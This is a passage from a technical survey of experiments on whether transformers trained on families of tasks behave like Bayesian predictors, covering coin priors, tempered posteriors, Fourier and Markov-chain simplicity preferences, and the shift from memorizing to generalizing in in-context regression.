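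Finally, they trained a network on a mixture of straight lines with various slopes and level sine waves. Given points from a mildly sloped wave, it predicted a sloped wave. No training curve is both sloped and wavy, but the average of a sloping line and a level wave is. The network's predictions matched the exact posterior more closely with further training, although the gains became smaller.

Bayesian averaging doesn't always find a good combination, even when one exists. Müller and colleagues showed this by adding downward steps to the first training set and testing on a bump, a curve that goes up and later comes down. An equal mixture of one upward and one downward step would reproduce the bump exactly. But each of those steps gets a large part of the data badly wrong, so the posterior gives them little weight and the combined forecast is much too flat. Adding points doesn't help, because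 each step gets some of the new points wrong too. The same thing happens with the fair coin, where a good set of weights exists but Bayes's rule doesn't select it.

More data can make the forecasts worse. Müller and colleagues calculated, without using a network, what happens when the prior contains coins of bias 0.3 and 0.6 and the true coin is fair. After a few tosses, the average forecast is close to 0.5. It then moves towards 0.6, because that coin fits the tosses slightly better and its advantage compounds as the tosses accumulate. After 100 tosses, the typical odds in its favour are several hundred to one.

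### Departures from the posterior

In the bump experiment, Müller and colleagues moved the upper and lower levels further and further apart, which made the data less probable under the training prior. The network followed the posterior at first, but at larger gaps it switched to something like a nearest-neighbour rule, which repeats the height of the closest point in the context. Such a rule would track a bump better than the flat posterior does, so departing from the posterior does not necessarily make a forecast worse.

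The network trained on lines and waves also differed from the exact posterior. Given enough points from a sloped wave, the posterior stops mixing lines and waves and converges on a wrong answer, but the network kept predicting a sloped wave. Its training included contexts of up to 100 points, so context length can't explain the difference.

The eight best networks also made a more systematic error. When the slope increased, they all made the wave taller than it is under the exact posterior. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the architecture, which is plausible, because unrelated random errors would not all make the wave too tall. The error is evidence of an inductive bias, but nobody has shown that the taller wave is simpler by any definition chosen beforehand.

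The 100 small networks that agreed about the inputs 0 and 1 but not about the values between them had no such common tendency. So how reliably a network behaves outside its training data depends on the problem as well as on how unfamiliar the input is. It can also depend on symmetries built into the architecture. Müller and colleagues point out that a network designed to be insensitive to shifts of the input will treat a shifted input predictably even if no such input occurred in training. *Position* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of network, notes that networks sometimes generalise beyond the support of their prior and sometimes approximate the posterior poorly within it. It describes when and why the approximation fails as an open question.

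### The 0.4 coin

Feder and Urbanke ran a test very close to Huszár's. They trained a two-layer transformer on coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, and gave it 4,096 sequences from a coin of bias 0.4. They measured the excess loss, the average number of bits per toss by which a predictor's loss exceeds that of one that knows the true bias. After 256 tosses, the exact posterior, which converges on the 0.2 coin, has an excess loss of 0.151 bits. The network's was 0.130 bits, the same as that of a constant forecast of about 0.21. A second network, trained on uniformly distributed biases, had an excess loss of only 0.003 bits on the same sequences.

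The first network's context contained roughly 40% heads, yet its forecasts stayed close to a coin from its training. This is strong evidence for the training prior, because the training loss did not require the forecasts to stay there. Giving a 0.4 coin a prior weight of 2^-20, a penalty of 20 bits, would have added less than 0.000002 bits to the loss on a whole training sequence. Over 256 tosses of a 0.4 coin, its log-likelihood exceeds that of the 0.2 coin by an average of 39 bits, enough to overcome the penalty in about 95% of sequences. The network's excess loss would then have fallen close to zero. So if the network had any simplicity prior over coins, it gave the 0.4 coin far less weight than a description as short as "2/5" would suggest.

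One possible explanation is that the two-coin forecast is a simple rule. It depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, and follows an S-shaped curve. A network that learned this curve from ordinary sequences could also apply it to improbable ones. In that case, an inductive bias towards simple predictors would lead the network to follow the training prior even on sequences that barely affect the training loss.

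The match was not exact, since the difference of 0.02 bits is about fifty times its standard error. The difference reached 0.039 bits after 97 tosses. In both cases the network's forecasts were better than those of the exact posterior. Feder and Urbanke suggest more generally that the architecture's own preferences are a plausible explanation for the direction in which a network departs from the ideal predictor. They trained only one network for each of the two priors, so the size of the departure may not be typical.

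A coin that changed its bias produced larger differences. Its bias was 0.2 for 128 tosses and 0.8 afterwards, but under the training prior a bias never changes. The ideal predictor therefore keeps favouring the 0.2 coin until the new tosses outweigh the old ones, which takes about another 128. The network was similarly slow but began to adapt a little earlier. Its excess loss was 0.17 bits lower than the ideal predictor's after 100 tosses at the new bias, but 0.03 bits higher by the end, after 128.

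### Sources with hidden structure

Feder and Urbanke's test with scrambled symbols shows the same persistence in a richer problem. If U and V are the two coordinates of a symbol, the ideal predictor's long-run penalty for continuing to treat them as independent is, in bits per symbol,

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V).

Here U′ and V′ are the next values, and H(A | B) is the average number of bits needed to specify A when B is known. The first two terms give the average number of bits needed to specify each coordinate's next value separately, and the third gives the number needed to specify both together using all the available information.

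The formula has no constants to fit, and the researchers evaluated it without using the network's forecasts. They also tested sources whose next symbols were less predictable than in the case with a 2.237-bit penalty. For these sources, the long-run penalty was 0.966 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the excess loss was 1.039 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor and 1.040 bits for the network.

In another test, one or both coordinates switched to new random transition probabilities after 256 symbols, with nothing in the input to mark the change. The ideal predictor treats the two coordinates separately, so two changes should add exactly twice as much loss as one. After 1,024 symbols, two changes had added 0.350 bits of loss, and twice the loss added by one change was 0.345 bits. Any other predictor that handled the coordinates separately and in the same way would also show this doubling, so the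 level of the loss is better evidence for the training prior. With both coordinates changed, the network's excess loss was 0.416 bits and the ideal predictor's was 0.417.

Feder and Urbanke also compared their networks with a simpler rule that only counts how often each symbol has appeared. They tested predictions made just after a symbol's first appearance, when the context contained no example of what follows it. In one family of sources, all symbols shared a tendency to be followed by certain others, and the ideal predictor could infer this tendency from the rest of the sequence. In the hardest setting, after 64 symbols, the counting rule's loss was 0.211 bits above the ideal predictor's, while the losses of two eight-layer networks were only 0.012 and 0.007 bits above it. In a family without a shared tendency, the ideal prediction is uniform, and a network trained on that family made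 almost uniform predictions. These contexts were typical of training, so the results are weak evidence about extrapolation. But they show that the networks had learned when evidence from elsewhere in the sequence was relevant, which a simple count can't capture.

### Whether architecture matters less in larger networks

Müller and colleagues argue that architectural biases become less important as networks grow, provided the networks can represent the posterior. Their experiments provide only limited support, because they tried networks with four and eight layers and kept those with the lowest training loss, which selects a good network but does not measure the effect of size. They did show that longer training improved the match for lines and waves.

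Feder and Urbanke's test with scrambled symbols gives better evidence. After 32 symbols, the two-layer network's loss was 0.320 bits above the exact posterior's in the less predictable case and 0.209 bits above it in the more predictable one. Four-layer networks trained on the same number of sequences reduced these gaps to about 0.09 and 0.06 bits. The test sequences came from outside the training family, so greater size brought the networks closer to the posterior even on sequences that training did not directly optimize them to predict.

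One reason not to extend this result to every unfamiliar input is that greater size doesn't necessarily remove a limitation of the design. The transformers used by Müller and colleagues, which can't distinguish five heads from fifty, would still average over their context if they had more layers of the same kind. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, studied a regression problem and found that normalisation (the rescaling of signals inside the network) and the number of attention layers were both important for handling more examples than in training.

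The other reason is that the training loss barely constrains a network's predictions in very improbable contexts, whatever the network's size. The claim that the architecture stops mattering is well supported for ordinary contexts and has some support for moderately unfamiliar ones, but nobody has shown that it holds for very improbable ones.

### Unfamiliar amounts of noise

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, found a clearer departure from Bayesian prediction. They trained transformers on linear regression, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The networks had to predict the output and estimate how uncertain that prediction was. The weights and the amount of noise varied from task to task, and the noise usually had a standard deviation close to 1. One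 network was trained on a pool of 4,096 tasks and another on 65,536, and both came close to the ideal predictor on familiar tasks.

The researchers then changed the typical noise level to 0.5, 2 or 4. The ideal predictor did well in all three cases. Its prior gave such levels a tiny but nonzero probability, so with enough examples it converged on the correct one. The fair coin, by contrast, had zero probability under the training prior. The transformers deviated from the ideal predictor, and they deviated more when the shift was larger or the pool was smaller. Liu and colleagues conclude that a near-ideal loss on familiar tasks doesn't show that a network performs Bayesian inference on unfamiliar ones.

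That conclusion is sound, but the experiment doesn't show whether the networks failed at Bayesian inference or did it with the training tasks as their prior. The ideal predictor used as its prior the full distribution from which the researchers drew the pool, while the networks saw only the tasks in the pool. Under the full distribution, a noise level of 2 or more has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so even the larger pool almost certainly contained no such task. A predictor whose prior was the pool would give a noise level of 4 zero probability, so it would fail to converge on it, as the networks did.

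### Longer contexts than in training

The prior can also be broad enough to prevent misspecification. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) studied a problem in which each of n counts has its own hidden average rate. The counts could be the number of accidents each of n drivers has in a year. An estimator has to guess the rates from all the counts, without knowing how the rates are distributed. During training, the researchers generated a new random distribution of rates for every example.

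For any actual distribution of rates below a known limit, the ideal estimator for this training prior provably has a squared error at most about 1/n above the lowest possible, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds because the prior puts enough weight near every possible distribution for the posterior to concentrate around the true one. Training on this prior corresponds to training on coins with uniformly distributed biases instead of two fixed ones.

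The theorem applies to inputs of the training length. On longer inputs, the architecture determines how much weight the evidence gets. The transformers in this study had no positional encoding, the signal that marks each item's place in the input, so each output depends only on its own item and on the proportions of the different values in the whole input. Writing the entire input twice leaves the outputs unchanged, whereas an ideal estimator would give a more confident estimate. In effect, a network trained on n items treats a longer input of m items as if it contained only n.

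The corresponding calculation is a tempered posterior, in which the probability of the data is raised to a power α before it multiplies the prior:

weight of a hypothesis ∝ prior × (probability of the data)^α, with α = n/m.

An α of 1 gives Bayes's rule, and a smaller α makes every observation count for less. If a network learned from 100 items and receives 400, α is 1/4.

Cannella and colleagues tested this prediction on transformers trained on only 2, 5 or 10 different distributions of rates, which made the exact calculation feasible. They drew the distributions at random 2,000 times and selected cases in which the ideal estimator made large errors, so that differences between it and the network would be easy to judge. They then compared the network's outputs with those of tempered posteriors for a range of values of α. With two distributions, the best-matching α was close to n/m for every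 combination of training and test length. The pattern also held for five and ten distributions, with larger error bars.

Bayesian inference under the training prior would keep α at 1 for inputs of any length. The training prior therefore determined the hypotheses in this experiment, while the architecture determined how heavily the evidence was weighted. Liu and colleagues also found that positional encoding mattered when they trained networks on contexts of up to 44 examples and tested them on up to 100. Without it, the networks' uncertainty estimates stayed close to ideal. With the standard encoding, performance dropped sharply beyond 44 examples, but it improved if random shifts during training had exposed the network to the later positions.

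Tempering could also produce a misleading result in Huszár's example. Suppose a network of this kind learns from sequences of 100 tosses and then receives a million tosses of a fair coin. Heads or tails will typically lead by about 1,000. With α = 0.0001, the posterior odds are then only about 2^0.1 to 1, so the forecast is very close to 1/2. The network would seem to have discovered the fair coin, even though its prior contained only the two biased ones. Testing it on a coin of bias 0.4 would reveal the difference, because the tempered posterior would still forecast 1/3, while a prior that includes the 0.4 coin would eventually lead to a forecast of 0.4.

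## Fourier series and Markov chains: when a preference for simplicity comes from the training tasks

Many training tasks can fit the same context. For example, seven points may lie on a slow wave and on many faster ones. If a network then predicts from the simplest candidate, that preference may come from the training prior rather than from a simplicity prior of its own. This can happen in two ways. Simple tasks may have been more common in training. Even if they weren't, Bayes's rule tends to favour a narrow family of tasks over a broad one when both contain a task that fits the context.

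### A fair coin against a coin of unknown bias

Suppose that half the training coins are fair, and each of the others has a bias drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A fair coin has a 252/1,024, or 24.6%, chance of giving five heads in ten tosses. A coin of unknown bias gives every number of heads from 0 to 10 with the same probability, 1/11 or 9.1%. Five heads therefore favour the fair coin by about 2.7 to 1. A fair coin gives nine heads only 1.0% of the time, so nine heads favour a coin of unknown bias by about 9.3 to 1.

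The calculation also works for one particular order of tosses. With an unknown bias, a sequence of h heads and t tails has probability h! t! / (h + t + 1)!, a formula that Feder and Urbanke use for their coins. For five heads and five tails, this probability is 1/2,772, compared with 1/1,024 for the fair coin, so the sequence is again 2.7 times as likely with the fair coin.

A family's marginal likelihood is the probability that the family as a whole gives to the data, and a Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. Lancaster University's lecture notes *Bayesian statistics* introduce the Bayes factor with the same example of nine heads in ten tosses. The posterior odds between two families equal the Bayes factor multiplied by the prior odds, which here are the ratio of the two kinds of coin in training.

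| Heads in 10 tosses | Bayes factor | Probability of a fair coin if 50% of training coins are fair | The same if 10% are fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 to 1 for fair | 73% | 23% |
| 6 | 2.3 to 1 for fair | 69% | 20% |
| 9 | 9.3 to 1 for unknown bias | 10% | 1% |

The first verdict reverses if 90% of the training coins have an unknown bias. The prior odds are then 9 to 1 against the fair coin, so five heads in ten flips leave unknown bias ahead by about 3.3 to 1. A network's next forecast would not reveal this reversal, since both families forecast 1/2. The forecasts differ after six heads in ten flips, when the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.53 if half the training coins are fair and 0.57 if only a tenth are.

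The family of unknown biases includes a bias of 1/2, so its best member always fits at least as well as the fair coin. The fair coin is still favoured after five heads because the family also gives probability to many other outcomes. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, uses this to explain why Bayesian inference can favour simple models without any explicit preference for them. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) distinguishes this automatic effect from the effect of giving simpler models more prior probability. *It's all in your head* (2026) calls the second effect a "manual razor" and discusses whether one should add it at all. In a trained network, the extra prior weight could come from the proportions of the training tasks or from the network's own inductive bias.

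The automatic Bayesian effect also differs from a simplicity prior based on description length, because it penalises a family for spreading its predictions widely, however short or long its description is. For example, a fair coin and a coin whose bias is known to be exactly 0.5137 give equally definite predictions, and five heads in ten tosses favour the fair coin by only 1.004 to 1. A description-length prior would favour the fair coin by about 10,000 to 1, because the other coin's bias takes four extra digits, or about 13 bits, to specify.

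### Reading frequencies off a network's predictions

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, tested whether transformers prefer simple curves. Each curve was a Fourier series, a sum of waves:

f(x) = a₀ + Σₙ [aₙ cos(nπx/5) + bₙ sin(nπx/5)], with n running from 1 to 10.

The frequency n is the number of full cycles between x = −5 and x = 5. Low frequencies give smooth curves, so a preference for them counts as a preference for simplicity. Networks trained by gradient descent have a known bias towards low frequencies, called spectral bias, so finding this preference would not have been surprising.

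In the first experiment, all 21 coefficients came independently from the same bell-shaped distribution, so every frequency was equally strong on average. The network received some points from a curve and predicted its height at a new position. To find out which frequencies the predictions contained, the researchers kept those points fixed and collected predictions at many positions to trace out the predicted curve. A discrete Fourier transform splits this curve into waves, and aₙ² + bₙ² gives the strength of frequency n.

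The network never favoured low frequencies. After two examples, all ten frequencies had similar strengths. After 21 examples, the same as the number of coefficients, the network had identified the frequencies in the context. If the true curve contained nothing above frequency 4, the strengths above 4 were close to zero.

The networks were trained to minimize squared error, so the ideal prediction is the posterior mean, the average of all curves weighted by their posterior probabilities. For this family of curves, a least-squares calculation gives the posterior mean exactly. A 12-layer network's predictions were close to it, at least for shorter contexts, and those of networks with 18 and 21 layers were even closer.

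The second experiment used ten families of curves in equal proportions. The first family contained only frequency 1, the second contained frequencies 1 and 2, and so on up to 10. Frequency 1 therefore appeared in all ten families and frequency 10 in only one. The researchers also rescaled the families so that their outputs had the same variance. This strengthened the low frequencies, because a curve made from fewer waves needs larger ones to reach the same variance. After a few examples, the network's predictions contained mostly low frequencies. With enough examples, it recovered the curve's true frequencies.

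The ideal prediction for a mixture is a weighted average of the predictions for the separate families:

prediction = Σᵢ βᵢ × (prediction for family i), where βᵢ ∝ αᵢ × pᵢ(context).

Here αᵢ is the share of family i in training, and pᵢ(context) is its marginal likelihood. The training prior favours simplicity in both ways here. Low frequencies are more common before the network sees any examples. And if the curve contains nothing above frequency 4, the families with a maximum of 4 to 10 can all fit it, but the narrower ones generally have higher marginal likelihoods. With fewer than 20 examples, the network did much better than a least-squares fit that always allowed all ten frequencies, but not as well as one limited to frequencies up to the true maximum.

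If the preference for low frequencies came from the training prior, training on mostly high frequencies should reverse it. Panwar and colleagues tested this using families of functions with frequencies up to 5. Every family contained frequency 5, but only one contained frequency 1. After a few examples, the network's predictions clustered near frequency 5. This is the most informative of the three experiments, because a network with a strong fixed preference for low frequencies should have kept favouring them.

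### Whether the transformers add nothing of their own

Panwar and colleagues conclude that "Transformers do not add any extra inductive bias of their own". The experiments support this for the predictions that a successfully trained network makes on the kinds of curve it was trained on. The agreement is quantitative for the single family but only in direction for the mixtures, because there the researchers compared the network with least-squares fits rather than with the exact posterior mean.

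The researchers did compare the network with the exact posterior mean for a simpler mixture. In a linear regression with ten weights, the first weight was 3 in half of the tasks and −3 in the other half, and the remaining weights were random. The weights implied by the network's predictions were almost identical to the exact posterior mean at every context length. The researchers then made tasks with a first weight of 3 twice as common as the others. With no examples in the context, the posterior mean of the first weight is 3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = 1, and the network's implied weight was also about 1. So the network had learned the proportions of the two families as well as the distribution of weights within each.

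The conclusion does not hold for the training process. The network learned the high-frequency mixture much more slowly than the low-frequency one, and it failed to learn a version with frequencies up to 10 at all. The training prior explains neither result, because it defines an equally exact ideal predictor in both cases. Panwar and colleagues suggest that complex training distributions are harder to learn. That would be an inductive bias over whole predictors, which affects whether training reaches the ideal one.

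This bias doesn't always favour the family with simpler tasks. Another mixture combined ordinary regression, in which all 20 weights mattered, with sparse regression, in which only three did. At first, the network used the solution for ordinary regression on both. Outputs in the ordinary tasks had a much larger variance, so those tasks probably dominated the loss. The network learned both solutions once the researchers rescaled the outputs or raised the share of sparse tasks to 87%. A sparse task has a shorter description, but its predictor has to identify which weights matter, so simple tasks can require a more complicated predictor. The timing of a test can matter too, because some networks that Panwar and colleagues trained on a limited set of tasks first generalized and later memorized.

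### Markov chains and nested regressions

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) studies task families in which every simple task is a special case of a complex one. The probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol in an order-1 Markov chain, and on the last three symbols in an order-3 chain. With an alphabet of three symbols, an order-1 chain has 3 possible histories and 6 free probabilities, while an order-3 chain has 27 histories and 54 free probabilities. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference.

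The researchers trained a transformer on equal numbers of order-1 and order-3 Markov chains, with new random probabilities for each sequence of 300 symbols. They compared its forecasts with bigram statistics, which record what has followed the current symbol, and tetragram statistics, which record what has followed the last three symbols. On new order-1 sequences the forecasts matched the bigram statistics, and on new order-3 sequences they matched the tetragram statistics. Both counts converge on the correct probabilities for an order-1 chain, so the network's forecasts apparently reflected the simpler of two adequate explanations.

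Deora and colleagues explain the choice with the marginal likelihood. For long sequences over three symbols, their approximation becomes

log p(sequence | order s) ≈ log(probability under the best-fitting chain of order s) − 3^s log T,

where T is the length of the sequence. If the source has order 1, the first term is nearly the same for both orders, and the penalty decides, at 3 log T against 27 log T. If the source has order 3, the better fit of the order-3 family grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the penalty, which grows only with log T.

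The formula exaggerates the penalty at 300 symbols because each three-symbol history occurs only about 11 times on average. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the approximation. For sequences from the order-1 family, the average logarithm of the Bayes factor in that family's favour is the KL divergence between the two families' distributions over sequences, which is never negative. The same holds for the order-3 family on its own sequences. An ideal predictor therefore tends to recognise which family a sequence came from, which looks like a preference for simplicity when the sequence came from the simpler family.

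The argument needs no approximation in the regression experiment. Half the tasks used all ten features of the input, the other half used only the first five, and the outputs had no noise. With six to nine examples from a five-feature task, many ten-weight rules fit perfectly, but the network's predictions were much closer to the five-weight solution. If a task used all ten features, the probability that a five-weight rule would fit six random points is zero. The posterior therefore puts all its probability on the simpler family, regardless of how rare that family was in training.

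Deora and colleagues saw the same behaviour with two small grammars. The complex grammar generates the pairs ab, ba, aa and bb with random probabilities, and the simple one generates only ab and ba. A context of 50 symbols holds about 16 pairs with their end markers. If none of the 16 pairs is aa or bb, the Bayes factor favours the simple grammar by (18 × 19)/6 = 57 to 1. The network's predictions on such contexts closely matched those of the simple grammar.

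A control experiment gives more direct evidence of where the preference comes from. Deora and colleagues trained networks only on order-3 chains and then tested them on order-1 sequences. The networks kept using three-symbol histories, as the ideal predictor for order-3 chains would, and their forecasts no longer matched the bigram statistics best. Likewise, a regression network trained only on ten-feature tasks kept using the ten-weight solution when five features were enough. If transformers had a substantial preference for simple tasks regardless of training, it should have appeared in these tests.

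These experiments compared the forecasts with raw counts rather than with the exact posterior predictive. Feder and Urbanke test a similar choice more precisely, between using the order of past symbols and using only their frequencies. In their sources with 64 symbols, a hidden depth sets how much each symbol depends on the one before it, with no dependence at depth 0. They trained one network on normal sequences and another on shuffled ones, which contain no information about order, and tested both on the same unshuffled sequences. At depth 0, the network trained on normal sequences did slightly worse at every length measured, as Bayesian prediction implies. At depth 3, after 64 symbols, its advantage was 0.263 bits per symbol, close to the calculated advantage of 0.262.

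### Effects of proportions, size and architecture

Deora and colleagues varied the share of order-1 sequences in training from 10% to 90%. Even at the lowest shares, the network learned to use bigram statistics on order-1 sequences. The training prior predicts this, because overcoming prior odds of 9 to 1 against order 1 takes only about three bits of evidence, and a long sequence provides far more.

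The opposite imbalance was harder to learn from. As order-3 sequences became rarer, the network took longer to learn tetragram statistics and tended to use bigram statistics on all sequences. An ideal predictor would still identify a long order-3 sequence if only 10% of the training sequences were order-3, so the training prior can't explain why a small share was enough for the simple family but not for the complex one. Larger batches, which contain more order-3 sequences per training step, reduced the problem. This suggests that the network was still learning, not that it had settled on a different prior.

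Size had a similar effect. A six-layer network whose internal vectors had only 30 components learned the bigram statistics but not the tetragram statistics. All the wider networks learned both, and did so faster the wider they were. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, needed considerably more capacity than transformers to choose the right order reliably. A small or undertrained network may therefore prefer simple explanations because it can't yet compute the complex ones. In Deora's chains this preference weakens with size and training, but the one that comes from the training prior remains.

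Simple solutions do not always come first in the regression networks. Deora and colleagues normally used a curriculum that started with few features and gradually added more. In a version with 20 features, the simpler tasks used only ten, and without the curriculum the network took substantially longer to reach the ten-feature solution on those tasks.

Deora and colleagues also tested orders that had not occurred in training. On order-4 sequences, a network trained on orders 1 and 3 used tetragram statistics, the closest match its training allowed. On order-2 sequences, its forecasts were almost equally far from the tetragram statistics and from trigram statistics, which use the last two symbols. The training prior rules out bigram statistics here, because an order-2 chain belongs to the order-3 family but not to the order-1 family. The prior also implies some smoothing of the tetragram counts,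 so the lack of a clear match with the raw counts doesn't necessarily mean that the network departed from the prior.

None of the main results in these experiments requires the network to have its own preference for simple solutions. However, the distribution of training tasks doesn't explain whether, or how quickly, a network learns the ideal predictor for its mixture of tasks. These results don't conflict with the bias measured in the Boolean networks, which had no distribution of tasks to learn from.

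### Language models with an unknown training mixture

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. Each prompt contained labelled rows of five to seven bits and a final row for GPT-4 to label. The simple rule copied the first bit. The complex rule took the majority of three bits in randomly chosen positions. In the ambiguous prompts, both rules fitted every example but gave different labels for the final row. Across 50 prompts, GPT-4's answers mostly followed the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers matched that rule more often, so it could use the rule to some extent.

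Deora and colleagues take this as confirmation that GPT-4 applies Occam's razor, and suggest that the tendency may be inherent to transformers trained on diverse tasks. The result is consistent with that, but it can't show where the preference comes from. The copying rule and a particular majority rule that fits all the examples both predict every label with certainty, so the Bayes factor between them is 1 and their posterior odds equal their prior odds. GPT-4's answers therefore indicate which rule had more prior weight. A simplicity prior would give more weight to copying because it has a shorter description. The training prior would do the same if copying the first item of a list is more common in text than taking a majority of three arbitrary positions, which seems likely. In the Markov chain experiments, the researchers set the proportions of the training tasks. We don't know those proportions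 for GPT-4, so we can't calculate what the training prior predicts.

A better test would use two rules where the one with the longer description is more common in the training data. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), an earlier study of GPT-3, comes close. It gave the model examples whose labels could depend on either of two features, and found that the model strongly preferred the sentiment of a text to superficial features such as punctuation. A program that checks for a punctuation mark is far shorter than one that judges sentiment, but people often label texts by sentiment and rarely by punctuation. The result therefore favours the training prior over a preference for short programs. It is less decisive against a preference for whatever is simple for the network to represent, since a trained language model may represent sentiment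 very compactly.

Language models don't consistently favour simplicity when they have to state a rule, either. Sun and Saparov (2025, *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*) asked models to write hypotheses that explain a set of observations. The models managed simple cases but had difficulty finding the simplest correct hypothesis in complex ones. But finding a short hypothesis requires search, so a model could fail at this task even if it gave short hypotheses more weight.

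Changing the training data gives more direct evidence. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) had language models predict points on random curves and calculated how probable the predictions were under different Gaussian-process priors. The predictions were most probable under priors for rough curves, even when the curves were smooth. This is partly an artefact, because rough priors give broad forecasts that make almost any prediction fairly probable. Even an ideal predictor for smooth curves seemed to prefer rough ones by this measure. After a correction, some of the models' predictions fitted smoother priors better, but the models still favoured curves that vary over short distances. Further training on a modest amount of data from smooth curves, which changed only a small fraction of the weights, shifted the preference towards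 smoothness. The original preference could still have come from the text, the architecture or both.

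## Linear regression with a limited set of training tasks

In the previous experiments, every training sequence used a Fourier series with new random coefficients or a Markov chain with new random probabilities, so the training tasks were practically the same as the population they came from. The training tasks and the population differ when an experimenter draws a fixed set of tasks and reuses it throughout training. "The distribution that generated the training data" can then mean either the set or the population. The memorizing predictor is ideal for the set, and the generalizing predictor for the population.

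*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) tested whether a transformer follows the distribution of its training tasks or its own preference for simple solutions. Each task was a vector of eight weights, w, drawn from a standard Gaussian. Each example consisted of eight random input numbers, x, and an output y = w·x + ε, where the noise ε had a variance of 0.25. Before training, the researchers drew M weight vectors, and every training sequence used one of them, chosen at random. The inputs and noise were new each time, so the network never received the same sequence twice, though it trained repeatedly on the same M tasks.

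The network predicted each of 16 outputs from the examples before it, and training minimized the squared error. The ideal prediction is then w·x with the posterior mean in place of w. For the finite set, the posterior mean is

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

Here wᵢ is the i-th training task, j indexes the examples in the context, and σ² is the noise variance. The estimate is a weighted average of the training tasks, with more weight on those that fit the examples better.

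For the Gaussian population, the posterior mean is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this ridge regression. It finds the weights that minimize the squared errors plus σ² times the sum of the squared weights, so it pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples. The formula contains no training tasks.

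### One observation and two estimates

Suppose each task is a single weight and the training set contains only +1 and −1. The noise variance is 0.25, and the context contains one example, with x = 1 and y = 0.4.

The weight +1 misses the output by 0.6 and the weight −1 by 1.4, so the squared errors are 0.36 and 1.96. Dividing their difference, 1.6, by 2 × 0.25 gives 3.2, so the odds in favour of +1 are e^3.2, or about 24.5 to 1. The memorizing estimate is therefore 0.961 × 1 + 0.039 × (−1) = 0.92. Ridge regression gives 0.4 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.32.

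More data widens the gap between the two estimates. After ten examples with x = 1 and an average output of 0.4, the memorizing estimate is 1 to many decimal places and the ridge estimate is 0.39.

Which estimate is more accurate depends on where the task comes from. After one example with x = 1, the memorizing estimate has an average squared error of about 0.07 if the true weight is +1 or −1, compared with 0.20 for ridge regression. If the true weight is a new draw from the standard Gaussian, the memorizing estimate's error rises to about 0.43, while ridge regression's stays at 0.20. Training uses only +1 and −1, so the memorizing estimate has the lower training loss.

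### From memorizing to generalizing

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks trained by Raventós and colleagues behaved like the memorizing predictor. They were close to ideal on the training tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, their error on new tasks fell well below the memorizing predictor's and approached that of ridge regression. They now generalized, but their error on the training tasks, which they were trained to minimize, was higher than the memorizing predictor's.

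Too little training could explain this, since a network needs time to learn thousands of tasks. If so, more sequences per task should bring the network closer to the memorizing predictor. The researchers added sequences in two ways, with larger batches and with more training steps. With up to 2^14 tasks, the extra data made the network's predictions on the training tasks more like the memorizing predictor's, but with 2^15 or more, it made them more like those of ridge regression. Both ways of adding data gave the same threshold. At 2^15 tasks, even the shortest of these runs included about 3,900 sequences for each task.

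A smaller network had its threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and eight times as much data did not change it. The researchers also measured when this network's predictions came closest to ridge regression before moving away from it. For sets of up to 2^10 tasks, this time grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. By this trend, the predictions for larger sets should have moved away later but still within the longest runs, and they never did. The learning rate was falling towards zero in these runs, which could have prevented a late change.

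Even 2^15 tasks cover the space of eight weights sparsely, since a grid with only four values per weight would have 4^8 = 2^16 points. The memorizing predictor for 2^15 tasks still does much worse on new tasks than ridge regression, so the network did not generalize simply because the two predictors had become the same. The threshold also rose slowly with the number of weights, from about 2^14 for 8 weights to 2^15 for 16 and 2^16 for 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

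The network might instead have memorized the tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues modelled this by replacing each training task with a small Gaussian cloud and choosing the cloud width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. With 2^13 or more training tasks, the network did better than even this blurred version of the memorizing predictor.

Panwar and colleagues found a similar change with a limited set of task families. Each family used 10 of the 55 possible squares and products of ten inputs, with new random coefficients for every sequence. The researchers trained networks on between 10 and 5,000 of the roughly 29 billion possible families. As the number of training families grew, the error rose on familiar families and fell on unseen ones until the two were almost equal. In a version with Fourier series, each family used three of 20 frequencies, and 100 of the 1,140 possible families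 were enough for the same result.

### Generalizing first and memorizing later

A network's behaviour can change during training in ways that its final behaviour doesn't show. Panwar and colleagues repeated the regression experiment and measured the error on new tasks throughout training. With 2^7 to 2^11 training tasks, this error first fell to match the error on the training tasks, and the predictions agreed with ridge regression. The error then rose, and by the end of training it lay between the errors of the two ideal predictors. With 2^12 tasks or more, the network's predictions came to agree with ridge regression and continued to do so. With eight tasks or fewer, the network never improved on new tasks. With 2^4 to 2^6 tasks, it improved somewhat but finally agreed with the memorizing predictor. Panwar and colleagues count this range as forgetting in their appendix but not in their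 main text.

Panwar and colleagues' boundary of 2^12 is lower than the threshold of 2^14 to 2^15 that Raventós and colleagues found for a network of the same size, but the two groups used different criteria. Panwar and colleagues checked whether the error on new tasks rose noticeably during one training run, while Raventós and colleagues checked which way additional data moved the predictions. The second test can detect a small drift towards memorizing in a network that still predicts almost exactly like ridge regression.

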